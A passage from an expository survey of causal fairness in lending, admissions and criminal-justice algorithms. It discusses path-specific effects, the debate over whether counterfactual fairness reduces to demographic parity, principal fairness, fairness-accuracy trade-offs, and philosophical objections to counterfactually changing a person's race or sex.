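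In this example, a Black applicant lives outside the affluent district and has a U_W of 2. Her income and score are both 32. We assume that she would have lived in the affluent district had she been white. To find how redlining affects her score, we change her race along both routes that run through postcode.

We first set her postcode to 1. We then recompute her income with the new postcode but her actual race, because we are not testing the direct route from race to income. This gives 30 + 10 + 0 + 2 = 42. Adding the five-point postcode bonus gives a score of 47, so redlining lowers her score by 15 points. The same method gives the results for other choices of route.

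| Routes that carry the change | Income | Postcode bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Race → income → score | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Race → postcode → score | 32 | 5 | 37 |
| Both routes through postcode | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| All three | 48 | 5 | 53 |

A path-specific rule requires the score to stay the same when race changes along the forbidden paths. If every path is forbidden, the rule becomes counterfactual fairness. *PC-Fairness* (2019) gives a general definition that covers both rules, in which the analyst chooses the paths and which facts about a person to take as given.

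### When the data can't give the answer

The row for race → postcode → score uses two postcodes for the same woman at once, a good one for the bonus and a poor one for her income. Her postcode is a "recanting witness", a variable that lies on a forbidden path and also influences the decision by a permitted one. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that, in a graph without hidden common causes, we can identify a path-specific effect from records only if there is no recanting witness. We could calculate the figure for this row only because we assumed the equations and the address she would have had as a white woman.

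Suppose that half of each racial group lives in a city's affluent district, where everyone has a high income, and that nobody elsewhere in the city does. A lender requires both an address in that district and a high income, so half of each group gets a loan. In one version of this city, race doesn't affect where anyone lives. Changing the race of Black applicants along the path race → postcode → loan therefore has no effect, and half of them still get loans. In another version, everyone would have lived in the other district had their race been different. The same change now gives every Black applicant an address that doesn't match their income, so none of them gets a loan. The two versions would produce identical records, and even an experiment that assigned race at random would not distinguish them.

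The combined effect through postcode doesn't have this problem, because changing address and income together leaves half of the Black applicants with loans in both cities.

Hidden common causes, such as the better schools in the admissions example, can also prevent identification. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) gives a graphical test for such cases. The test is whether forbidden and permitted paths from the attribute both lead into the same group of variables linked by hidden causes.

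Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, suggest several remedies. Analysts can try to measure the hidden cause or find a good stand-in for it. They can constrain the combined effect of a wider set of paths, if the data identify that effect and all the paths push in the same direction. The combined effect is then at least as large as the one that matters. For the woman above, the 15 points through postcode are an upper limit on the 5 that come from the bonus. Analysts can also calculate a range for the effect. In general, this was an unsolved problem when Nabi and Shpitser wrote, but *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a later method.

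Zhang and colleagues instead delete arrows into the decision until the effect becomes identifiable. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success", because the real causes do not change. The criticism is right about an outcome such as reoffending, which no analyst controls. It is weaker for a lender's own decision, because a lender that stops using a variable does remove the arrow, although it also loses any legitimate information the variable carried.

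### Removing the forbidden influence

After establishing that an effect is identifiable, a developer still has to build a model without it. Nabi and Shpitser fit the model that best matches the data while keeping the path-specific effect close to zero. They think of this model as describing a "fair world". New applicants come from the actual world, where their incomes and qualifications reflect discrimination. The method therefore replaces the affected facts about each applicant with averages from the fair world.

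Forbidding a protected attribute to influence decisions can make predictions less accurate. In American census data, Nabi and Shpitser forbade the direct effect of sex on having a high income and its effect through marital status. Together, these effects multiplied a woman's odds of a high income by 3.16 when the model treated her as a man. Removing them cut accuracy from 82 to 72 per cent, because the final model could no longer use an individual's education or occupation. Accuracy fell less, from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent, when they predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data and forbade only the direct effect of race, whereas deleting race reduced it to 64.0 per cent.

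Chiappa and Gillam's method corrects the affected facts and keeps the rest of the information in them. Suppose a court forbids the lender to use the effect of pay discrimination on income. A white applicant from the affluent district who earns 48 has a U_W of 2, and the method recomputes her income without the bonus for being white, as 30 + 10 + 2 = 42. The lender still knows she earns 2 more than the average for someone in her position, which averaging would have hidden.

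On the same census task, Chiappa and Gillam's method kept accuracy at about 79 to 80 per cent for much of the training. The method relies on the estimated background factors being free of the protected attribute. If the model misses part of the influence of sex on marital status, that part ends up in the estimates and passes into the "fair" prediction. Chiappa and Gillam therefore penalise any difference between the sexes in these estimates. With enough training under this penalty, accuracy dropped to 74 per cent, no better than a model that had learned nothing.

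### Who decides which routes are legitimate

None of these methods can determine which causal paths should be forbidden. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice a "domain specific issue". A construction firm could reasonably give applicants a fitness test but an accountancy firm could not, even though both causal graphs have the same path from sex through the test to the hiring decision. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) also leaves the choice to ethical standards and context. *SPARC* (2024) instead always treats the direct path as explicit discrimination and influence through other variables as possibly legitimate.

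So far, mostly the researchers who wrote the software have chosen which routes to forbid, and they disagree. In the COMPAS analysis, Nabi and Shpitser assumed for illustration that race is allowed to influence a prediction through prior convictions. In Kusner and colleagues' example of the city, arrests depend on where police patrol, which is a reason to forbid that route. Chiappa and Gillam say that the effect of sex through choice of department at Berkeley is not unfair. Kusner and colleagues accept that effect only on the view that applicants controlled their choice, which assumes that free will overrides any cultural pressures that shaped it.

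Courts have settled part of the question. In a 1996 ruling cited by Nabi and Shpitser, a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else had been the same. This test covers the direct path from race to the decision, while the other paths fall under disparate impact law.

A lender that decides which of its own variables are legitimate has a reason to approve all of them. The sceptical presumption of Kilbertus and colleagues guards against this because any route that nobody has justified counts against the lender, whereas the benevolent presumption allows routes that nobody has thought about. It seems best to start from the sceptical presumption, require the lender to propose exceptions, and have a regulator or court rule on them. Silva, too, treats the choice of what to protect as a value judgement that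 no automated procedure should make.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness, despite its causal modelling, is basically equivalent to demographic parity, a much simpler rule under which every group gets the same distribution of predictions. They offer a proof in each direction.

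Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if fair predictions depend only on background factors and these factors are independent of race. All groups then get the same distribution of predictions. The red-car insurer satisfies demographic parity, since it predicts a risk of 0 for half of each group and 1 for the other half.

Silva accepts the result for such cases but not in general, because a fair prediction may also use variables that are associated with race but not caused by it. In the original version of the lender's model, for example, race doesn't affect postcode, and the score W − 6A + 5Z is counterfactually fair. White applicants still average 6 points more because more of them live in the affluent district, and demographic parity would forbid that gap.

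To argue the converse, that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness, Rosenblatt and Witter take any score that satisfies demographic parity and treat the score itself as the hidden background factor. Background factors stay the same when race changes, so the score is counterfactually fair in this model. They acknowledge that their argument lets them build whatever causal model they choose. Silva objects that they cannot make a computed number a cause just by calling it one.

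Silva's counterexample can be illustrated with invented exam marks. Suppose that marks follow a bell curve in each group, with an average of 50 for Black applicants and 60 for white applicants and a standard deviation of 10 in both. A university scores each applicant by how many standard deviations they are above their own group's average, which satisfies demographic parity. A Black applicant with a mark of 60 gets a score of 1. Had she been white, she would have needed a mark of 70 to get the same score. She would certainly have got it if the marks people get as members of one race perfectly predict the marks they would get as members of the other. If the two are unrelated, her expected mark as a white applicant is 60, which gives a score of 0. We cannot learn from data how closely the two marks are related, because nobody sits the exam as both a Black and a white person.

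In a starker case, the model from Loftus and colleagues in the first section, half of each group gets a loan, so demographic parity holds, but race decides every application. Rosenblatt and Witter could describe the same approval rates with a different causal model in which race decides no applications, but this would not help an applicant whom the lender had refused because of her race.

Silva is therefore right that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are different rules, and the title of Rosenblatt and Witter's paper is wrong as a general claim. Their argument is stronger when applied to how people use counterfactual fairness in practice. They report that two simple methods for achieving demographic parity did better than three algorithms for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. One of the three was a model that only omits race and sex, which Kusner and colleagues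 had rejected, so the comparison is only partly a test of counterfactual fairness. But the Level 3 model in the law-school test subtracts from each student's marks the part that race and sex predict, which gives every racial group about the same average prediction. An analyst who adopts such equations for convenience, without evidence about causes, does extra work to get something close to demographic parity.

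Rosenblatt and Witter also want a fair method to preserve the order of people within each group, and found that the algorithms for counterfactual fairness often changed it. Silva replies that the law-school marks are so hard to predict that even an ordinary regression ranks students poorly compared with their actual results.

Demographic parity requires the hypothetical lender to close the 6-point gap that comes from postcode. Counterfactual fairness permits the gap, but only if the lender can defend its claim that race did not determine where its applicants live.

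## Rules based on what the decision would achieve, and their cost

Counterfactual fairness compares an applicant with the person she would have been as a member of another group. Other rules compare her with real applicants from other groups who would have the same outcome as her under each possible decision. A college that follows such a rule may prefer applicants who would graduate to those who would drop out, but it must treat equally promising white and Black applicants alike.

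### Three rules about potential outcomes

Let D = 1 mean that a college admits an applicant, and let Y = 1 mean that she earns a degree, there or elsewhere. Y(1) is whether she would earn a degree if admitted, and Y(0) is whether she would earn one if rejected.

Counterfactual equalized odds is equalized odds with Y(1) in place of the observed outcome:

P(D = 1 | A = 1, Y(1) = y) = P(D = 1 | A = 0, Y(1) = y) for both values of y.

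The rule requires the college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. A bail judge who followed this rule would show neither of the two racial gaps that economists measured among New York's judges.

Counterfactual predictive parity concerns only the people the college turns away. Among them, the share who would have graduated if admitted must be the same in each group:

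P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 1, D = 0) = P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0, D = 0).

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose a rule that uses both potential outcomes. Principal fairness holds when the college admits the same share of each group among people with the same pair of outcomes:

P(D = 1 | A = 1, Y(0) = y, Y(1) = y′) = P(D = 1 | A = 0, Y(0) = y, Y(1) = y′) for all y and y′.

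An invented college with 100 white and 100 Black applicants satisfies principal fairness and breaks the other two rules.

| Type of applicant | White applicants | White, admitted | Black applicants | Black, admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would graduate either way | 50 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| Would graduate only if admitted | 30 | 12 | 60 | 24 |
| Would not graduate either way | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 |

Within each type, the college admits white and Black applicants at the same rate, which is 80, 40 or 10 per cent depending on the type. Of the 80 people in each group who would graduate if admitted, the college admits 52 white applicants and 40 Black applicants, so counterfactual equalized odds fails. Among rejected applicants, 61 per cent of the white applicants and 69 per cent of the Black applicants would have graduated, so counterfactual predictive parity fails too.

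The rules disagree because this college prefers people who would get a degree even if it rejected them, and more of those people are white. If white applicants can more often graduate elsewhere because their families can pay for it, principal fairness lets that advantage raise their chance of admission. For a lender, principal fairness and counterfactual equalized odds are the same rule, because nobody repays a loan they never received and Y(0) is therefore zero for everyone.

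Nobody can see an applicant's type, but a college can sometimes work out how many applicants of each type it admitted. Suppose an experiment shows that 80 per cent of white applicants would graduate if admitted and 50 per cent if rejected, and that admission never prevents anyone from graduating. Then of 100 white applicants, 50 would graduate either way, 30 only if admitted, and 20 not at all. The college's records show that two admitted students dropped out, so it admitted 2 of the 20 who would not graduate either way. Ten rejected applicants graduated elsewhere, so it admitted 40 of the 50 who would graduate either way. The other 12 students it admitted are therefore among those who would graduate only if admitted. Without an experiment, Imai and Jiang need to assume that the records contain everything the decision-maker took into account. That assumption is often false for judges.

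*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* uses an experiment in Dane County in which the judge saw a risk score in some cases and not in others. Within each type of defendant, it measures the largest difference between groups in the judge's decisions, then compares that difference between the two sets of cases.

Principal fairness does not require asking what someone would have been like as a member of another race, but it applies only to groups and can permit open use of race. Imai and Jiang give an example in which everyone has a score between 0 and 1, and people with higher scores are more likely to belong to one of two groups. Each type is equally common in both groups and at every score. A decision-maker who accepts members of the higher-scoring group from 0.8 and everyone else from 0.4 accepts 36 per cent of each group and of each type, which satisfies principal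 fairness. The policy violates counterfactual fairness, however, because a person with a score of 0.6 would be rejected as a member of the higher-scoring group and accepted as a member of the other. A single cut-off of 0.4 satisfies counterfactual fairness but violates principal fairness, because it accepts 84 per cent of the higher-scoring group and 36 per cent of the other.

### Policies that nobody would choose

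In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Shroff and Goel object to most causal fairness rules on the ground that they make everybody worse off, including the people they are meant to protect. The argument starts from a class of stakeholders who all want the college to produce graduates and who differ in how much they also want a diverse student body. For each of them, the value of admitting an applicant with features X = x is

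u(x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to the under-represented group, 0 otherwise).

The weight λ is zero for someone who cares only about graduates, and larger for someone who also values diversity. One policy strongly Pareto dominates another if it fits within the same number of places and every stakeholder in the class prefers it.

When two applicants are of the same race, these stakeholders all prefer the one more likely to graduate. If a college admits a Black applicant with a 50 per cent chance of graduating and rejects a Black applicant with a 70 per cent chance, they would all like it to swap them. To rule out such swaps, a policy must set a single cut-off for each group, though the cut-offs may differ between groups.

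Counterfactual equalized odds requires two equalities, but a college with two groups can satisfy only one. It has only two cut-offs to adjust, and the number of places ties one to the other.

Suppose 500 white and 500 Black applicants compete for 500 places at a college. White applicants' chances of graduating are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Black applicants' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, because many of them went to worse schools. If the college sets cut-offs of about 0.71 for white applicants and 0.58 for Black applicants, it admits 66 per cent of the applicants in each group who would graduate. But it admits 34 per cent of the white applicants who would drop out and only 18 per cent of the Black ones.

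To equalise both rates, the college has to select Black applicants less accurately than it could. Their prospects vary more than white applicants' do, so any cut-off separates future graduates from future dropouts better among Black applicants. The college must therefore decide some of their cases at random.

| Policy | Graduates among those admitted | Black students admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off (0.67) for everyone | 417 | 167 |
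| Best policy under counterfactual equalized odds | 390 | 229 |
| Cut-offs of 0.75 (white) and 0.50 (Black) | 406 | 250 |

The last policy does better than the middle one in both respects, so every stakeholder in the class prefers it. It also satisfies demographic parity, which requires only one equality, so two cut-offs are enough to meet it.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every distribution of features and outcomes. In the exceptions, the cut-offs that satisfy one equality happen to satisfy the others too, but would stop doing so if the applicant pool changed slightly. The theorem covers counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness and path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness. It requires that applicants' values don't bunch at a few points, because a college could then satisfy more equalities by choosing at random among tied applicants.

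They also simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with places for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a group with fewer educational opportunities, which lowers their preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test score. The published settings imply that a disadvantaged applicant whose preparation is average for that group has a 50 per cent chance of getting a degree if admitted and a 38 per cent chance if rejected. For an average applicant from the other group, the figures are 73 and 62 per cent. Under each rule, the researchers found the best policy for a stakeholder with λ = 1/4. In every case, some other policy produced both more graduates and more diversity.

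### How a fairness rule can force a lottery

In the simulation, the best policy under counterfactual fairness was to give every applicant the same 50 per cent chance of admission, whatever their score. The best policy was the same under a path-specific rule that forbade only the influence of race on test scores through educational opportunity.

To prove this, suppose test scores can be low, middle or high, and that white applicants with high scores have the best chance of admission of any applicants, say 90 per cent. If one of them had been Black, she could have had any of the three scores. The rule therefore requires her 90 per cent chance to equal an average of the chances for Black applicants with low, middle and high scores. None of those chances exceeds 90 per cent, and an average can equal the largest number in it only if all the numbers are the same. So every Black applicant must have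 a 90 per cent chance.

If a white applicant with a low score had been Black, he too would have had one of the three scores that each give a 90 per cent chance, so his own chance must also be 90 per cent. Everyone then has the same chance, and it can be no higher than 50 per cent because there are places for only half the applicants.

The college may still use any feature that the forbidden influence doesn't affect. If it also recorded applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, admitting people by age would satisfy the rule but serve no purpose.

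The proof depends on how widely the counterfactual scores vary. If being Black lowered everyone's score by exactly ten points, a white applicant's score would determine the score they would have had as a Black applicant, and the college could satisfy the rule with cut-offs ten points apart. The lender in earlier sections avoids the lottery because, in its model, being white adds exactly $6,000 to anyone's income. Kusner and colleagues also assumed a uniform effect when they fitted additive equations to law-school marks. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such effects exceptional, and they are probably right that race affects different people's scores by different amounts. A developer who avoids the lottery by assuming a constant shift is relying on an equation that no data can confirm.

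In the simulation, the college has to hold a lottery partly because it can't measure preparation directly. The path-specific rule lets race influence admission through preparation, so if the college could measure preparation, it could admit the best-prepared applicants and satisfy the rule. Instead, it sees only a test score that mixes preparation with the influence the rule forbids. Some versions of path-specific fairness require equality only on average across broad groups, not for each combination of features. The lottery proof doesn't apply to those versions, though the dominance theorem usually does.

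### How far the theorem reaches

The dominance result applies only if stakeholders agree on what makes one applicant of a given race better than another, and they may not. In the simulation, admission raises the chance of earning a degree by 12 percentage points for an applicant whose preparation is average for the disadvantaged group, but by only about 3 points for a very well-prepared one, who would probably graduate anyway. Someone who wants as many people as possible to earn degrees, at any college, would prefer the first applicant, while someone who wants the college's own students to graduate would prefer the second. If the stakeholders include both of these people, the theorem no longer applies.

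This approach also assumes that fairness matters only through its results. An applicant who loses a place because of her race may still object, even if the policy produced more graduates. Nilforoshan and colleagues explicitly take a consequentialist view, on which a college should include diversity among its goals and then pursue those goals without further constraints.

An American college could not lawfully use the cut-offs that did best in the comparison, because they differ for white and Black applicants and the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). The ruling is little reason to prefer counterfactual equalized odds, though, because the best policy under that rule also selected the two groups by different methods.

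"Almost every" describes how often a rule makes outcomes worse, not how much worse. In the example with 500 places, requiring equal error rates meant 16 fewer graduates and 21 fewer Black students, a loss some people might accept. A college that allowed small differences between groups could lose less.

The paper also proves this result for ordinary equalized odds, whose two equalities create the same difficulty, so the problem is not specific to causal rules.

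Counterfactual predictive parity is a partial exception. When the outcome is a yes or no, it demands only one equality, so a pair of cut-offs can sometimes satisfy it without waste. But it works badly in the case that usually motivates fairness rules, where one group has worse prospects on average. At any common cut-off in the example, the rejected Black applicants have weaker prospects than the rejected white ones. To narrow that difference, the college would have to raise the cut-off for Black applicants, rejecting some with better prospects, and lower it for white applicants. The difference vanishes only when the college has admitted every white applicant and rejected every Black one. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that the rule leads to dominated policies in a family of cases like this, in which each group's chances follow a beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve.

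Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, base a method on this objection. They first find the policies where neither group's welfare can be improved without reducing the other's, and then choose the fairest of these by the decision-maker's preferred measure of fairness. The order matters because a health programme designed only to equalise benefits between two groups could do so by treating nobody, which the first step rules out. If the college above counts graduates as the benefit and measures unfairness by the gap in admission rates, the method selects the cut-offs of 0.75 and 0.50.

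They search for undominated policies by maximising weighted averages of the two groups' welfare, using every possible weight. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) points out that this technique can miss some undominated policies. Suppose three policies give the two groups benefits of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4. None of them dominates another, and many people would call the third the fairest, but no weighted average ranks it first.

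### The price of closing each path

When lawyers and developers discuss the downside of fairness, they usually mean a loss of accuracy, not of welfare. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure how much a predictor's error grows when a developer removes the direct, indirect or spurious effect of the protected attribute. They call the increase for each effect its path-specific excess loss. Dividing the reduction in the gap between groups by this loss gives a causal fairness-utility ratio, which shows where a developer can reduce a disparity with the least added error.

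In a variation on their linear example, suppose a college predicts first-year marks for equal numbers of white and Black students, and the white students average 8 points more. Four of those points come directly from race and four come through earlier schooling. Differences in schooling unrelated to race also affect marks, with a standard deviation of 6 points.

If the college removes the direct effect, its predictions are 2 points too low for white students and 2 too high for Black students, which adds 4 to the average squared error. If it also removes the indirect effect, it can't use schooling at all. Its predictions are then 4 points off for each group, which adds 16 to the original error, and losing the other information in schooling adds another 36. The total increase is 52, and 48 of it comes from the second step. In the reverse order, removing the indirect effect adds 40 and removing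 the direct effect adds 12. Plečko and Bareinboim average over the possible orders, which gives 8 for the direct effect and 44 for the indirect effect. Each removal cuts the gap by 4 points, so removing one point of disparity adds 2 to the error if it comes from the direct effect and 11 if it comes from the indirect effect.

Much of this cost comes from requiring each effect to be zero separately. A counterfactually fair predictor could subtract the 4 points that race contributes through schooling and still use all the other information about a student's education, at a cost of 16 instead of 52. This difference may help explain the results in *FairPFN* (2025), which tested a neural network for tabular data on law-school and census records. The network reduced the average effect of the protected attribute on its predictions to below 0.01, with accuracy comparable to that of an unconstrained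 model. The average total effect can be that small even when the direct and indirect effects are not zero, because they can offset each other.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension from a causal viewpoint. They explain that studies finding little or no trade-off often enforce equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies, or calibration, which the most accurate score satisfies. A developer with good data may lose very little accuracy under either rule. But if race influences the outcome, even a perfect prediction of that outcome violates a rule that requires removing race's causal effect.

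### When the outcome is the wrong yardstick

Both kinds of cost depend on the outcome the researcher counts. If professors grade Black students unfairly low, a higher graduation count partly reflects more students whom professors treat well. The dominance theorem would still hold for a corrected outcome, but someone would have to decide what outcome each student deserved.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Zou and Khern-am-nuai trained a model on American lenders' past mortgage decisions and then made it treat racial groups more equally. The gap in approval rates fell from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Approvals of Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of others rose by 6 per cent. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and 15 points for Black applicants, while the false positive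 rate more than quadrupled. But the model was trained to predict the lender's decision, not repayment. A "false positive" was therefore an applicant the model approved but a lender had refused, and the figures don't measure how many of these applicants would have defaulted.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a similar argument about COMPAS. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to be labelled high-risk in the scores the researchers analysed, and 2.7 times as likely in the predictions of a simple model trained on those scores. When the researchers imposed demographic parity, accuracy fell from 76 to 53 per cent for Black people and from 82 to 78 per cent for everyone else, which looks like a large loss.

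They reply that the loss of accuracy is largely an illusion, because accuracy here means agreement with arrest records, while courts care about crime. They cite estimates that Black people make up 29 per cent of drug arrests but about 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users. A model that predicts fewer arrests of Black people could therefore predict offending more accurately, even if it predicts arrests less accurately. They add that several models can often predict equally well, so a court may find a less discriminatory one without losing accuracy, even when accuracy is measured against arrest records.

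Their published counts cover 1,244 people and rely on follow-up data from ProPublica, which show whether police rearrested each person within two years of release. The article uses "positive" inconsistently. In the figures below, it means low risk, as in the article's conclusion. The two unconstrained models differ because the researchers ran a separate search for each rule.

| Model | Labelled high-risk, not rearrested | Labelled low-risk, rearrested | Share of Black people labelled low-risk | Share of others labelled low-risk |
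|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, first search | 90 | 231 | 65% | 87% |
| Demographic parity | 3 | 421 | 98% | 99% |
| Unconstrained, second search | 141 | 151 | 52% | 78% |
| Equalized odds | 39 | 261 | 75% | 90% |

The demographic-parity model achieves equality by labelling almost everyone low-risk, so a judge could get almost the same result by ignoring the software. The model identifies only 20 of the 441 people whom police later rearrested, compared with 210 for the unconstrained model. Biased policing of Black people can't justify all of that drop, because the model also misses nearly all the rearrested people who weren't Black.

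Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that these records can't establish a cost to public safety, but for the same reason the records can't rule one out. Both authors accept that a fairness constraint may correct too much or too little, and that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested. To decide whether a given correction is the right size, a court would need an independent estimate of how far arrests overstate offending by Black people, probably for each type of crime, since the evidence on drug arrests is of little use for robbery.

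The equalized-odds model supports their case better. It made 300 mistakes about rearrest, against 292 for the unconstrained model, and cut the number of people wrongly labelled high-risk from 141 to 39. This fits Plečko and Bareinboim's explanation for studies that find no trade-off. But the model only partly equalized error rates. Among people whom police later rearrested, it had labelled 51 per cent of Black people and 72 per cent of others low-risk.

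## What it means to change a person's race or sex in a model

In the lending example, a Black applicant with a score of 47 would have scored 53 had she been white, assuming she earned a white worker's pay but kept the same address. The answer depends on what "had she been white" means. If only the race on her application form changes, her score stays at 47. If she had been born to white parents, she might have settled outside the affluent district, in which case her income and score would both have been 30 + 0 + 6 + 2 = 38. Several critics argue that better equations can't remove this ambiguity, because the idea of changing a person's race or sex is confused.

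### No causation without manipulation

The oldest version of the objection is the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) attributes to the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland. For Holland, asking what would have happened to someone under another treatment makes sense only if they could, at least in principle, have received that treatment in an experiment. An experimenter can choose whether to give a patient a pill but cannot assign a person a race. On this view, race does not cause anything, and the arrows from race in a causal graph have no clear meaning.

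The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others reply that something can be a cause even if no experiment can change it. The Moon causes tides, although nobody can move it. This is a good answer to the claim that causes must be things people can control, but it leaves the counterfactual just as vague. We know roughly what would be different if the Moon were further away, whereas with race it isn't even clear when the change would happen. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, point out that birth is not a natural starting point, because the race of a child's parents comes earlier.

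### If the effects of sex are part of what sex is

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object instead to modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism, so an analyst can change one without changing the others. Splitting the effect of sex on university admissions into direct and indirect parts relies on this assumption. The analyst imagines that women choose departments as men do, while admissions staff still react to women exactly as before.

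Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex can't work like this. As a social status, being a woman consists not only in having a certain body but also in how people treat women and what they expect of them, such as that they won't study mathematics. These patterns are part of what sex is, so they can't also be separate effects of it. If they changed, sex would mean something different, and we would have no reason to expect admissions staff to react to it in the same way.

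They compare sex with religion. A causal graph might show being Catholic as a cause of going to Sunday Mass. But if every Catholic started attending Saturday services at a temple instead, "Catholic" would mean something different, and we couldn't assume that employers would respond to it as they do today.

Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it is not wrong in the special way that sex discrimination is, because attached earlobes have no social significance. They would gain it if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. The direct effect of sex is therefore objectionable because of the wider pattern that causal graphs classify as indirect effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that there is little moral justification for separating direct from indirect effects.

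This argument is strongest as an objection to using a decomposition to predict the results of reform. If half the applicants in mathematics were women, staff might stop thinking of it as a male subject, and today's estimate of the direct effect would be out of date. The argument is weaker as an objection to measuring how staff behave now. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic may never go to Mass, and similarly an individual woman may apply to study mathematics. The usual formula for the direct effect compares men and women who applied to the same department, so nobody's choice of department has to change. The earlobe example helps explain why a direct effect of sex is morally wrong, but gives no reason to doubt that one exists.

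### Which race, and which alternative world

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, examine the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." Before a developer can judge whether it is true, they argue, the developer must say what race is. They describe three views:

- If race is a biological trait, a developer could in theory change the trait and keep the person, but this view is scientifically outdated.
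- If races do not exist, there is nothing to change.
- If race is a social status that history and unequal power have created, it is arguably not something a developer can switch for one person.

Counterfactual fairness therefore seems to need the biological view, which few of its supporters would defend.

The developer must also choose which alternative world to compare with ours. A common approach is to pick the most similar one, but there is no neutral way to measure similarity. Depending on the measure, the most similar world in which Nora is white could be one where she has the same home or one where she has the home that a white family would probably have had. A causal graph makes the choice explicit, but it reflects the standpoint of whoever drew it. Kasirzadeh and Smart therefore want developers to state which view of race they have adopted, whom they consulted, what they hold fixed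 and why, and whether these choices could harm efforts against racial injustice.

Those requests are sensible, but the argument from the three views is too hasty. In a later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an anthropologist visiting a society that believes in witches. Even without believing in witches, the anthropologist can study how people react when they believe a woman is one. Similarly, someone who denies that races exist, or who thinks society created them, can study what happens when a loan officer perceives an applicant as white.

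### Race as shorthand for many smaller changes

Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race in a model as a "notational shortcut" for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible alone, though nobody could make them all together. For the lending applicant, these changes could include a different name on her form, employers who paid her as they pay white workers, and estate agents who had shown her parents other houses. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, similarly propose dividing race into elements whose effects researchers can study.

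This reply accounts for earlier discrimination, such as the $6,000 a year the applicant lost to local pay practices. Kusner and colleagues would even extend the protection to her mother's race. But the counterfactual has no definite meaning until someone writes out the list, and her score could be 38, 47 or 53 depending on what the list contains.

Kusner and colleagues modelled 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014, of which 5,659 led to arrest. Their model estimates that there would have been 3,722 arrests had all the men been white and 6,439 had all been Black Hispanic. It includes only two causes of arrest: race, and a hidden trait called "criminality" that is assumed to be unrelated to race. Any other difference between the groups, such as how heavily police patrolled the places where they stopped people, would therefore count as an effect of race, so the figures can't be used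 to separate the effect of officers' prejudice from that of patrol patterns. Kusner and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration and claim no solid theoretical basis for it.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, replace a person's actual race with the race that the decision-maker perceives, which an experimenter can often change, for example by altering the name on a form. This approach also specifies when the change occurs. In a 2007 blog post, *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner places it at the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race, so everything that happened earlier stays the same.

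For the lending applicant, this means changing only the race on her form, so the lender passes the test and the analysis leaves out what her employers did. Greiner acknowledges that the approach works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened before that first perception. We usually excuse an employer for unequal schooling, so a study of hiring can compare applicants with the same education. We may be less willing to excuse a university that spends less on women's sport because its female students show less interest in it. Stereotypes probably shaped that interest, so comparing men and women with equal interest would hide the problem.

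Gaebler and colleagues apply the same idea to existing records. In their main example, a prosecutor decides whether to charge people the police have arrested. The officer and the prosecutor each perceive the person's race, so we can imagine changing only the prosecutor's perception, by editing the arrest report. Let A be the race the prosecutor perceives, 1 for white and 0 for Black, and let D(a) be 1 if the prosecutor would charge the person after perceiving race a. The effect of perceived race is the average of D(0) − D(1) among arrestees. An analyst can calculate it much as they would the direct effect, by comparing charging rates for Black and white arrestees whose cases match on everything else recorded, then averaging the differences over all arrestees.

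This works if Black and white arrestees with the same recorded details don't differ in anything else that influences the prosecutor, and if each kind of case includes people of both races. The analyst doesn't need to know why the police made each arrest, even if they discriminated. In simulations, Gaebler and colleagues recovered the true effect when their data included the police reports the prosecutor had read. Without the reports, they underestimated discrimination in charging.

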